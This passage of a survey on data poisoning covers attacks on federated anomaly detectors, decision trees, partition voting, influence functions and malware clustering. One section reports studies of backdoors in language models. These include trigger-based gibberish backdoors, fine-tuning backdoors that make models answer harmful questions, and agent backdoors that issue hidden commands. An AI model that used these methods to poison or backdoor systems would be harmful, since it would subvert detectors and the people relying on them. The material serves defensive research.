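| 3,149 | 4 | 32 | 350 |
| 40,000 | 41 | 405 | 4,445 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume that the fake clients report only suitable rare pairs, which would look very odd. An attacker who mixed in ordinary launches would need more clients. For comparison, 83 fake clients among the 247 honest ones would together hold the 25% share that the busiest client had before the cap.

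The cap protects much less against an attacker who inflates one rare pair. A client that devotes a share *q* of its launches to the pair adds about *q*/*n* to the pair's share of the global model. To make the pair as common as chance predicts, *q*/*n* has to be about p(parent) × p(child). If each program accounts for 1% of launches, as in the worked example, the product is 0.0001. With 247 clients, the attacker has to devote only 2.5% of one client's launches to the pair. With 3,149 clients, the attacker needs about a third of one client's launches. With 40,000, one client can't supply enough launches, but four fake clients that report only this pair could, as could 40 that each devote a tenth of their launches to it.

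Kirichenko and colleagues pointed out that a capable attacker would probably use several clients, either by compromising real machines or by inventing fake ones (a Sybil attack). Strong authentication makes Sybil attacks harder, particularly if every client needs a paid licence or a secret signing key. But it doesn't protect against compromised real machines, and some services cannot authenticate clients because they promise anonymity. Other defences look for groups of clients that submit suspiciously similar data, but an attacker can vary what each fake client sends.

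### Why a few clients can outvote thousands

Marchal and colleagues tested normalisation later in 2020, using tables from 3,149 clients. They also tested two methods meant to resist extreme values when combining the tables. One took the median of the counts reported for each pair. The other, a trimmed mean, discarded a fixed fraction of the largest counts for each pair before combining the rest. The researchers numbered the anomaly categories from 1 to 10 this time, so category 2 corresponds to category 10 in the earlier experiment.

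They chose five target pairs that started in category 6 or 7 and inflated each pair's count to try to move it into category 1. The table shows how many of the five reached category 1 or 2. The last column shows how much each method changed the model when there was no attack, measured as the average number of categories that pairs moved. This average covers only pairs that were in category 1 or 2 before or after the change of method.

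| How the server combines tables | One attacker | Five attackers | Ten attackers | Average shift with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding raw counts | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |
| Normalising, then trimming 10% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tested | 0.75 |
| Trimming 30% | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tested | 0.96 |
| Trimming 50% | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.13 |
| Median | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.92 |

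Normalising barely slowed a single attacker, in line with the calculation above. The median and the 50% trim stopped one attacker completely but failed against ten, who made up only 0.3% of the clients.

The median is supposed to resist manipulation as long as most clients are honest, and here more than 99% were. It failed because only one to five honest clients had seen and reported each target pair, so attackers needed to outnumber just those few. The one pair that withstood five attackers was Teams.exe starting OUTLOOK.EXE, which five honest clients had reported, and a sixth attacker would have broken the tie.

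This problem is likely to affect any detector that looks for rare events, because the events worth faking are those few honest machines have seen. Most pairs in this dataset appeared on fewer than 10 of the 3,149 clients. When Marchal and colleagues added unrelated pairs to move the thresholds, the compromised client was often the only one reporting a given pair, so the median was whatever value the attacker had sent. None of the methods fully protected the model against that attack, which typically moved a target from category 6 to category 4.

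The last column of the table gives another reason not to use these methods here. With no attacker present, most of them moved the average pair by nearly a whole category, and the median and the 50% trim moved a few pairs by as many as five categories. A shift of five can take a pair from category 6 to category 1, which is what the attacker was trying to achieve.

### Rejecting whole clients

Marchal and colleagues had more success with a filter that rejects a suspicious client's entire table before the server adds it to the others. This is also an outlier check, but it measures only how much of a client's activity is rare, not which programs the client runs. For each of the nine categories above category 1, the filter calculates the share of the client's launches in that category and the largest share due to any single pair, giving 18 numbers per client. Two honest machines with few programs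 in common may still have similar values, because nearly all of their launches are ordinary.

In one test, the researchers poisoned copies of 500 honest tables by adding 1,630 launches of a single category 6 pair to each. The largest share due to any one category 6 pair rose from around 0.00001 in the honest tables to between 0.01 and 0.1 in the poisoned copies, at least a thousand times higher.

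The filter fits an ellipse around the 18 numbers of unpoisoned tables and rejects any table that falls outside it. The researchers compared it with AUROR, an earlier method that sorts clients into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect. They poisoned 1,000 tables for each of the five target pairs. The new filter caught all of them, whether the attack inflated the target pair or added unrelated pairs. AUROR caught between 87% and 100% of the tables with inflated pairs and between 66% and 96% of those with unrelated pairs.

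The difference was larger when the researchers divided an attack among 50 clients, so that each table contained only a fiftieth of the extra launches. The new filter missed one table across the five pairs. AUROR caught as few as 7 of the 50 for one pair and also rejected more than 500 honest clients. Patel (2021) notes in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* that a single missed table out of 50 supplies only 2% of the launches the attack needs. But when the attacker uses only one client, a single miss lets the whole attack through.

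The filter caught all the inflated pairs at a strict setting, which also rejected 6.1% of honest tables. A more lenient setting rejected only 0.1% of honest tables and still caught every table in the attack with unrelated pairs. But in a smaller preliminary test that mixed nine attacks, the lenient setting missed 23 of 4,500 poisoned tables. An attacker who can choose which machine to compromise, or can try repeatedly, might produce a table that the filter misses. The simulated attackers also adapted to the filter only by dividing their launches among more clients, so the results give little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows which 18 numbers it uses.

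The researchers tested the lenient setting from July to October 2020 on more than 40,000 tables a day. The filter rejected between 20 and 80 tables a day, and the rate stayed steady for three months without retraining. Infrequent retraining also improves security by giving attackers fewer chances to poison the filter itself. The trial measured only false alarms, because the researchers knew of no attack during that period.

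Most of the rejected tables came from clients that the filter rejected only once. A few dozen clients had their tables rejected between 10 and 45 times, and the researchers looked into 20 of them:

| What the client was doing | Clients |
|---|---|
| Running repetitive maintenance tasks on a server | 5 |
| Running rare but harmless software that launches many processes | 4 |
| Starting to use newly installed monitoring software | 3 |
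| Installing software, updating it or troubleshooting | 3 |
| Undergoing a penetration test, an authorised mock attack | 2 |
| Launching the same process over and over because of a fault | 1 |
| Doing unusual work such as malware analysis | 1 |
| Nothing abnormal | 1 |

Marchal and colleagues argued that it was good to exclude the faulty machine, the malware analyst and the two machines under test, because the model would otherwise have learned to treat their activity as normal. But if the filter keeps rejecting tables from the servers and the machines with rare software, the model never learns that their routine activity is harmless, and it may raise false alarms on them. The researchers suggested explicit exceptions for such activity, or separate models for groups such as servers.

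## How many tampered samples it takes

In the F-Secure experiments, a handful of attackers could outvote thousands of clients about a rare event, so their share of all clients hardly mattered. An attack on a classifier that learns from labelled samples can also depend either on the number of poisoned samples, *p* (the poison count), or on the poison share, *p*/*N*, where *N* is the size of the training set. If a training set grows from one million samples to 100 million, the share of 100 poisoned samples falls from 0.01% to 0.0001%. Whether this makes the model safer depends largely on where the new clean samples fall.

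### A leaf that takes the majority label

A decision tree sorts files by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, and each series of answers ends in a leaf. In the simplest kind of tree, every file that reaches a leaf gets the label shared by most of the training samples there. If a leaf holds *m* untampered samples, all labelled malicious, adding *m* + 1 samples labelled harmless to that leaf changes its label to harmless, however large the rest of the training set is.

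| Clean samples in the training set | Clean samples in the leaf | Poisoned samples needed | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 21 | 0.0021% |
| 100 million, with no new ones in the leaf | 20 | 21 | 0.000021% |
| 100 million, with the leaf growing in proportion | 2,000 | 2,001 | 0.0020% |

The number of poisoned samples needed to control a leaf's label stays constant only if the leaf gains no clean samples as the training set grows. If the leaf had none to begin with, one poisoned sample is enough. If the leaf grows in proportion to the training set, an attacker must poison a constant share of the set. Security data contain both cases. A popular browser adds new clean samples with every release, while a payroll tool written for one machine may only ever add one.

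A large leaf can also be easy to flip, because the attacker only has to overcome the difference between the two classes. If a leaf holds 520 malicious samples and 500 harmless ones, adding 21 harmless samples is enough. Changing existing labels requires fewer samples, since each change removes one malicious sample and adds one harmless one. In a leaf with 20 malicious samples and no harmless ones, changing 11 labels is enough.

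Real products are more complicated than this model. The training algorithm chooses the questions from the data, so poisoned samples can change which leaves exist. Engineers often set a minimum leaf size, which merges sparse leaves with their neighbours, and they usually combine hundreds of trees that divide the data differently. The model is therefore more useful for predicting how an attack scales than exactly how many samples it needs.

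Many classifiers also have a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, which can make a fixed number of samples less effective as the data grow. Suppose that *p* poisoned samples share a feature that no clean sample has, and that the model would have to add *r* to their scores to fit their labels. With a squared loss, training picks the weight *w* on that feature that minimises

(*p*/*N*)(*r* − *w*)² + *λw*²

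where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is *w* = *rp* / (*p* + *λN*). Without a penalty, *w* equals *r*, and one poisoned sample has as much effect as a thousand. With *λ* = 0.001, 100 poisoned samples in a training set of 100,000 get half the weight they need. In a set of 10 million they get about 1%, and the attacker would need 10,000 samples to get back to half, which is the same share as before. This happens because the penalty is weighed against the average loss. If engineers reduce *λ* in proportion as the data grow, *λN* stays the same, and so does the count the attacker needs.

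### About 250 documents in language models of any size tested

The best-known evidence for a constant count of poisoned samples comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and increased the clean text in proportion to model size. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They trained 72 models, using three random seeds for each of 24 combinations.

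The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this 22-fold difference in share barely changed the result. Under the leaf model, a possible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no examples of the trigger followed by normal writing. But a single document is far from enough, even when no clean examples contradict it. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned text, because packing many poisoned samples into the same step made each one less effective.

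The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made the model answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed how many poisoned samples the attack needed. But the added samples were mostly harmless questions. The clean samples most similar to the poisoned ones were harmful questions followed by refusals, and there were always as many of these as there were poisoned samples. The experiment shows that unrelated clean data give little protection, but not how much closely related clean data would help.

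The number of poisoned samples needed can be higher than 250. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden commands to other software. In its 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned samples, even when they made up almost half of the training set. Success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned samples again predicted the outcome better than their share of the training set did, but this was a weaker test than the one by Souly and colleagues because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Near the threshold, the random seed determined whether an attack worked.

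There are several reasons not to apply these counts directly to security classifiers:

- Each of the 250 documents contained several hundred random tokens (words or fragments of words) after the trigger, and the model learned from predicting every one of them. A malware classifier usually learns from one label per file.
- Many security classifiers are trees or linear models, where minimum leaf sizes and penalties can blunt the effect of a few samples.
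- The trigger phrase was practically absent from clean text. Some telemetry features are just as empty, but others gain clean samples every day.
- The attacker wrote both the trigger and the response to it. Someone who submits a file to a vendor still has to get the wrong label attached to it.

Because the Drebin malware experiment used only one training set, it doesn't show whether the average of 77 poisoned apps or their 0.1% share would stay the same in a larger one.

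The language-model backdoors were also less durable than readers might expect from the headline number. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened them, and in Souly and colleagues' tests, those planted in early training did not survive later fine-tuning. The tests covered only a few simple behaviours.

### Theory on count and share

Two theoretical papers from September 2026 help explain when each quantity matters. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how strong a trigger has to be as the share of poisoned samples shrinks. In their model, the attacker takes a fraction *π* of one class, adds the trigger by shifting each sample a distance *α* in a fixed direction, and gives it the other class's label.

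A linear classifier then gains a weight in that direction proportional to *πα*. A test sample with the trigger is shifted by *α*, so its score changes by an amount proportional to *πα*². To keep this change constant, the attacker must strengthen the trigger in proportion to *π*^(−1/2), or tenfold if the share falls to a hundredth. A neural network that learns its own features can respond to the square of the shift, which makes the effect proportional to *πα*⁴. The trigger then only needs to grow as *π*^(−1/4), or about 3.2 times for the same reduction in share. In tests on synthetic data and three sets of small images, the trigger could also be weaker for networks that learned their own features than for networks with fixed features.

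This narrows but does not close the gap between the theory and the language-model results. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout while the tampered samples' share of the data fell 22-fold. Under the formula, that fall would require a trigger 4.7 times stronger in a linear model and 2.2 times stronger in a feature-learning one. The difference probably arises because clean samples in the theoretical model also vary in the trigger's direction. As the data grow, more clean samples penalize a large weight in that direction, much as *λ* does. Clean samples add no such penalty when the trigger is a phrase that never appears in clean text.

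General damage follows the poisoned share of the training data much more closely. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how much worse a model becomes on ordinary data. In smooth models, a small poisoned share *ε* moves the parameters by an amount proportional to *ε*. The clean model sits at the bottom of its loss curve, where the curve is flat, so the loss rises only in proportion to *ε*². If the number of poisoned samples stays fixed while the dataset grows 100-fold, the damage therefore falls 10,000-fold.

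That rule didn't fit the language models trained by Halder and colleagues, where the damage was proportional to a power of *ε* that was not a whole number. The researchers show that such powers can arise when rare, very large values carry much of the useful information and training caps extreme values. A higher cap keeps more of that information but also gives poisoned samples more influence. In one version of their model, with fairly heavy tails (the frequency of extreme values falls with the cube of their size), the damage is proportional to *ε*^0.6. A 100-fold fall in the share of poisoned samples then reduces the damage only about 16-fold, much less than the smooth case would suggest.

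### Poisoning one group of samples

Ordinary data already contain small groups with few clean samples, so an attacker can target one without a trigger. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tried to make models fail on one such group without affecting their performance on other data. Their simulated attacker did not know the training data but had a separate sample from the same source. The attacker sorted this sample into about 100 clusters, chose one, and added copies of its members to the training data with a wrong label. The number of added samples was usually half, one or two times the size of the group.

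On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adding 126 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the 25,000-image training set, produced a 74% error rate in one group. In the five worst-affected groups, adding as many poisoned images as there were clean ones raised the error rate by an average of 62 percentage points, while accuracy on all other images fell by about 1.3 points.

The leaf model predicts a sudden and complete reversal once the poisoned samples outnumber the clean ones, but the experiments did not show one. Doubling the attack from one to two times the group's size added almost no damage in the worst-hit CIFAR-10 groups, and no group in any data set fell to zero accuracy. The damage also depended on how much of the model was retrained. On film reviews, an attack twice the size of the group raised the error rate in the worst five groups by an average of 30 points when the whole language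 model was retrained, but by only 6 points when most of it stayed fixed. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more boundaries specific to one group, which would bring them closer to a tree with many leaves.

They also proved a version of the leaf argument for models that decide group by group. If the smallest group makes up a share *s* of the population and the training set has *n* samples, fewer than 2*sn* poisoned samples are enough, with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−*sn*/2). The factor of two allows for a training set that contains more of the group than expected. For a group that makes up 0.002% of a million samples, *sn* is 20, so fewer than 40 poisoned samples are enough, with a probability above 99.99%. The bound grows with *n* if the group keeps its share. But new singletons kept arriving in Microsoft's data, so a larger security data set may contain more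 small groups rather than larger ones.

None of the data sets in these experiments came from security products. The attack also depends on the wrong labels reaching the training set uncorrected, which is easy to arrange in a simulation.

### Some targets are much easier than others

Where the poisoned samples lie can matter more than how many there are. In controlled experiments in *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), five to ten relabelled samples close to a decision boundary gave a better than 95% chance of moving all the samples near the boundary into the attacker's chosen class. Attacks that put their samples in densely populated regions needed far more. Near a boundary, the model is already close to undecided, as in the earlier example of the leaf with 520 votes against 500, so a few samples can change its decision.

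Targets also differ in how easy they are to attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 900 attacks, each meant to make a model put one of 100 test photographs of planes in one of nine other classes. The attacker knew the training data and the model's design and could alter 1% of the training images, but not their labels. Each attack got eight attempts. The average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely between attacks. While 58.67% of the attacks succeeded every time, 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

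Without running an attack, Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets would be easy to poison. They trained clean models from 100 random starting points and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly over 40 rounds of training. Images that the models often misclassified during training were easier to poison, with an average success rate of 93.83%. For images the models classified consistently, the rate fell as low as 47.28% for some target classes. A vendor could similarly look for files whose verdicts change from one retraining to the next. Bad Rabbit, which only just crossed the blocking threshold, would probably have been one of them.

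For linear classifiers, researchers can bound the number of label changes needed to attack one test sample. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) define a training set's robustness for a given test sample as the smallest number of label changes that allows some linear classifier to fit all the resulting labels and give the test sample the attacker's chosen label. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works.

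Their software instead calculates a lower and an upper limit on the number. For the lower limit, it divides the training set into parts, finds the exact minimum number of changes needed in each part, and adds these minimums together. The total can't be too high, because any set of changes that works for the whole training set also works within every part. For the upper limit, it finds a set of changes that works and counts them.

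Across 15 data sets, the average robustness was as low as 3%. In one set of handwritten digits, changing two labels among thousands was enough to make the classifier read a particular 0 as a 4. This contrast is consistent with the differences between targets that Xu and colleagues found. A linear classifier has one boundary for the whole data set, so moving it past a typical sample misclassifies many others, whereas moving it past a sample next to the boundary affects few others. A security model with millions of features may be less robust than the 3% average, because an unusual file can have features of its own whose weights the attacker can change with little effect on other files.

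Gupta and colleagues' definition can give too low or too high an estimate of how many tampered samples an attack needs. The estimate can be too low because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and the vendor's training may produce a different one. The definition also requires a perfect fit, so in noisy data it counts label changes that only fix existing inconsistencies and that an attacker would not need.

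### Voting by models trained on separate data

A defender can guarantee that an attack needs at least a certain number of poisoned samples by limiting how many models each sample can affect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each sample determines which part it goes into, so adding one sample doesn't move any of the others. An inserted sample therefore affects only the model trained on its part and can change at most one vote.

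Suppose that 700 of 1,000 models call a file malicious and 300 call it harmless. Each inserted sample can switch at most one model's vote, which reduces the gap of 400 by two. After 200 insertions, the vote can be no worse than 500 to 500. The verdict therefore withstands 200 insertions if ties count as "malicious", and 199 otherwise. Deleting a sample counts the same as inserting one. Altering a sample counts as two changes, because the new version may fall in a different part of the training data, so the verdict withstands about 100 alterations.

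The guarantee holds no matter how unusual the poisoned samples are or how they are labeled. It also holds if the training set is already poisoned. If the observed vote is 700 to 300, for example, removing up to 199 poisoned samples would not have changed the verdict. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks (2023)* points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained without any poisoning.

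Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model learns from only 1/*k* of it. The last column below gives the number of insertions or deletions that provably cannot change the correct verdict for half of the test images.

| Data set | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
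| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

With *k* models, no verdict can withstand more than *k*/2 changes, so a stronger guarantee requires more models. But past a certain point, the models become so inaccurate that they stop agreeing, and the guarantee shrinks. Of these cases, the traffic signs most resemble a security data set with many small malware families. They have 43 classes of about 900 images each, so each model trains on about 18 images per class when there are 50 models and about 9 when there are 100. That reduction cut the accuracy of the vote from 89% to 56%.

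Levine and Feizi avoid most of this loss in a second version, which lets every model learn from all the images but only from its own part of the labels. With 400 models, it classified 95.80% of the traffic signs correctly and withstood 176 label changes. But the guarantee assumes that the attacker can change only labels, so it would not cover attackers who write the files they send to a security vendor.

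A truly rare class fares worse than traffic signs. If a malware family has 100 samples and the vendor trains 1,000 models, only about 95 of the models will be trained on any of those samples. The other 905 must recognise the family by its resemblance to other malware. If they all classify it as harmless, the vote is wrong by 905 to 95, and the guarantee protects this wrong verdict against about 400 changes. With 50 models, about 43 would be trained on the family, but no verdict could withstand more than 25 changes.

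A better algorithm may not be able to avoid this trade-off. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning (2022)* proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as the models learn from as few samples as possible. If a model needs ten examples to recognise the family of 100, at most ten models can have enough, and a vote among them can withstand no more than five changes.

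## How far extreme or misplaced samples can move a model

Partition voting limits how many models a sample can affect, but the sample can still badly damage the one model that learns from it. The amount of damage depends on where the sample lies relative to the rest of the training data. This effect is easiest to see in an average.

### How distance multiplies a sample's effect

Suppose that a detector learns how much data a server normally uploads per hour. The *n* honest samples have a mean of *μ*, and an attacker adds *p* samples that each lie a distance *d* above it. The new mean is

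(*nμ* + *p*(*μ* + *d*)) / (*n* + *p*) = *μ* + *pd* / (*n* + *p*)

The shift is proportional to the distance, so an attacker with few samples can compensate by placing them further away. Statisticians use the term "leverage" for the power a sample gets from its position.

With 10,000 clean samples and 100 poisoned ones 50 standard deviations from the clean mean, the mean shifts by 5,000/10,100, or about 0.5 standard deviations. If the vendor caps every value at 3 standard deviations, the same 100 samples shift it by only about 0.03, and the attacker would need 2,000 samples to shift it by 0.5. The cap reduces the shift but doesn't eliminate it, because capped samples still pull the mean in the attacker's direction, as do poisoned samples that the attacker places within the cap.

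Distant samples distort the standard deviation even more than the mean. The 100 uncapped samples raise the measured standard deviation from 1 to about 5. If the detector flags anything more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, its threshold rises from 3 to 15.6, and an attack at 10 would pass. A vendor who calculates the cap from the poisoned data will also set it at 15.6, and the samples can then shift the mean by 0.15 instead of 0.03.

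### Influence in a classifier

A classifier has many parameters instead of one mean, but there is a similar calculation. An influence function estimates how the parameters would change if one training sample counted slightly more. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this older statistical tool to modern machine learning. Adding a sample changes the parameters by about

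−(1/*n*) *H*⁻¹*g*

Here *g* is the gradient of the sample's loss, which measures how hard the sample pushes on each parameter. *H* measures how sharply the average loss rises when the parameters move, and the sharper the rise, the less the sample shifts them. For a mean, *g* is −*d* and *H* is 1, so the estimated shift from *p* samples is *pd*/*n*, which is close to the exact answer.

In logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, a sample's push on the model's weights is the size of its features multiplied by the probability the model assigns to the label the sample doesn't have. A sample with extreme features therefore has little effect if its label matches a confident prediction. For example, suppose a model has a single feature with weight 1, and a sample's value for that feature is 10. If the sample has the predicted label, its push is 10 × 0.000045, or 0.00045.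 If it has the opposite label, its push is almost 10, about 22,000 times as much. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) calls the first kind of sample a good leverage point and the second a bad one. A bad leverage point's label can still be correct, because it only has to differ from the model's prediction. The harmless apps that StingRay filled with malicious features may have worked partly this way.

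How well a model resists an extreme or misplaced sample depends on how many other samples vary in the same direction. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under 10, three of whom had returned. When the researchers removed 20 of the 21 who had not, the model misclassified many of the children in the test set. For one of those misclassified children, each of the four children left in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Hardly any other patients in the data constrained the weight on the feature that marked a patient as a child.

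A sample that looks ordinary in the raw data can also be extreme in the features that a model uses. In another of Koh and Liang's experiments, a neural network classified photographs as dogs or fish, and only its last layer was trained on the 1,800 training photographs. Altering one training photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, flipped the network's classification of 57% of 591 test images, each attacked separately. Altering ten flipped all but one. The pixels had moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but the network's internal features had moved by about the whole of that distance. Koh and Liang expected such attacks to be harder on larger training sets.

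Later work has found influence functions less reliable for neural networks. Influence functions assume that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that neural networks usually violate such assumptions. Another large source of error, according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), is the assumption that retraining starts from the finished model. Randomness in training can also hide the effect of a single sample. In a small network studied in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), the predicted and actual effects of removing one sample were almost uncorrelated until the researchers averaged over a very large number of retrained models.

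Attackers usually add poisoned samples in groups, and Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the estimate can be inaccurate when a whole group changes the model substantially. For the mean, the estimate *pd*/*n* is twice the true shift if the attacker adds as many samples as there are honest ones.

Influence functions may therefore be more useful for deciding which samples to inspect than for predicting damage. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of 4,147 emails in a spam data set and simulated a person checking them. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss and much faster than checking at random.

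### Which models limit the pull of one sample

With a squared loss, a sample's influence on the model grows with its error, without limit. With a logistic loss, the error's contribution levels off because a probability cannot exceed 1. But a linear model multiplies that contribution by the sample's features, so a distant sample can still have unlimited influence, as *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) notes. Limiting a sample's influence therefore requires bounding the contributions of both the error and the features. Kernel methods can do this because they compare samples using a similarity score that may have a maximum. For kernel-based regression, *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007) proves that a bounded score gives bounded influence only if the loss rises at a limited rate, as the logistic loss does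 but the squared loss does not.

*The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015) compares other losses. The Huber loss, which grows linearly once the error is large, reduces the influence of bad leverage points but doesn't bound it. The biweight loss, which levels off for large errors, does bound it, as does least trimmed squares, which leaves out the samples with the largest errors.

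A wrong label can have a large influence on a model even when that influence is bounded. For a sample at a fixed position, the influence is always bounded because the label can take only a few values. Still, *A new robust approach for the polytomous logistic regression model* (2024) notes that ordinary logistic regression with several classes is well known to be harmed by wrong labels.

| Model | What happens as a contradictory sample moves further out |
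|---|---|
| Linear model | Its pull grows with its features, unless the vendor caps them |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | Its effect on other regions fades |
| Decision tree | Nothing changes once it is past the last threshold |
| Neural network | No general rule, because the network learns its own features |

If a decision tree's highest threshold for a feature is 30, a value of four billion has the same effect as a value of 40, although a sample with either value can still help flip the label of its leaf.

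One malware test loosely fits this pattern. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, altered harmless programs so that a detector would call them malware, and altered malware so that it would pass as harmless. They then added the altered files to the training data of a detector built from boosted trees, which correct one another's errors. At a contamination rate of 10%, the detector caught 59.6% to 63.8% of malware, depending on how the files were altered, compared with 62.4% before the attack. The training set had only 2,000 samples. Six of the eight alteration methods had targeted a neural network, so many of the altered files may not have been unusual inputs for the boosted trees.

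### Far-out samples in an intrusion detector

A one-class support vector machine learns only from normal samples, drawing a boundary around them and flagging whatever falls outside. *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* (Zhang, Cushing and Grosso, 2022) tested one that monitors system calls, the requests that programs make to the Linux kernel. The detector describes each trace of system calls by how often each call occurs in it.

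The researchers added traces of real attacks to the normal training data, in amounts equal to 5% to 20% of the number of normal traces. The simulated attacker knew the model and chose which traces to add. Adding the traces furthest from the decision boundary did the most damage, and could lower accuracy to 0.5 with less than 10% added. Half of the test traces were attacks, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Traces close to the boundary did harm only when their number passed a threshold, which varied between attacks. Across all the strategies, accuracy fell to 0.5 in most settings.

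The detector used a Gaussian kernel, so a single distant trace should have had little effect on the rest of the boundary. The collapse probably occurred because a setting in this type of model limits the share of training samples it can leave outside the boundary. If the attack traces exceed that share, the model has to enclose some of them, and it then accepts similar attacks as normal.

The results may overstate the damage. One attack, which adds a user account, had only 91 traces. The design requires about 83 of them in the test set and at least 37 in the poisoned training set, so some traces probably appeared in both. A detector is especially likely to accept a trace it has already learned as normal.

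Zhang and colleagues then filtered the training data with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups samples by density. The filter keeps every trace that has at least 100 others within a distance of 0.3, keeps those neighbors too, and discards the rest. If it finds more than one cluster, it alerts an expert instead. In the user-account test, accuracy returned to 0.84, compared with 0.85 before the attack. In the other tests, accuracy came close to its original value or slightly exceeded it.

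The filter succeeded partly because it used 100 neighbours. The public data set supplied about 750 normal training traces, so at any poison level below 13% there were fewer than 100 attack traces, too few to form a dense region of their own. The filter would treat a legitimate but unusual program with fewer than 100 traces the same way. The attacker also did not try to evade the filter.

### Samples placed between groups

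A sample can do more damage in the gap between two groups than far away from everything. Malware analysts use clustering to sort new, unlabeled samples into families. Single-linkage clustering, a common method, merges two groups if a sample in one is within a cutoff distance of a sample in the other. Suppose the cutoff is 0.49 and the closest samples from two families are 0.8 apart. If an attacker adds one sample halfway between them, it is 0.4 from each, and the families merge. A sample more than 0.49 from everything else forms its own group.

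*Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) tested this on Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by its behaviour in a sandbox. Malheur sorted half of a public collection of 3,131 samples from 2009 and earlier into 40 clusters. Adding 2% of bridging samples, or about 30, reduced these to five clusters, or roughly one merge per sample. With 5%, or about 80, Malheur put everything into a single cluster. Malware samples given random extra features had no effect on the others because they landed too far away.

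Biggio and colleagues required every bridging sample to derive from real malware, and the attacker could only add actions to it. This sometimes made it impossible to place a sample in the middle of a gap. On 657 samples from 2013, the attack stalled before merging all the clusters because the bridging samples were too far from the families they were meant to connect. The researchers suspected that having fewer features in this collection, 78 instead of 85, constrained the attacker more.

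The attacker in these tests knew all the data, the features and the cutoff. Single linkage is also unusually fragile, because one pair of samples decides each merge. A method like DBSCAN requires several neighbours before it joins two regions, so the attacker would probably need many more samples to fill each gap.

### Samples from a class the model doesn't know

An attacker can also use samples from a kind of data the model has never seen. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) labelled all the training images of one class as another. The model had no separate category for the hidden class, so it learned to treat those images as part of the class they were labelled as. Against a malware classifier, an attacker might get a new malware family into the training data labelled as harmless. Unlike a backdoor, this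 attack needs no trigger, because the model would learn to classify the whole family as harmless.

The researchers used two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ten classes from TinyImageNet, and trained a model for each of the 90 possible pairs of hidden and target class.

| Data set | Attack success rate | Accuracy on known classes | Accuracy without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
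| TinyImageNet subset | 77.2% | 72.6% | 74.0% |

A clean model also has to assign images of an unknown class to one of the known classes, but averaged over all pairs of hidden and target classes, it would choose the target only one time in nine. The attack therefore made a very large difference, while accuracy on the known classes barely changed. The hidden class was absent from the ordinary test data, and few other samples lay in its part of feature space, so there was little in training to counteract the wrong label. But in CIFAR-10, the relabelled images made up a tenth of the training set, and the results don't show how few would have been enough.

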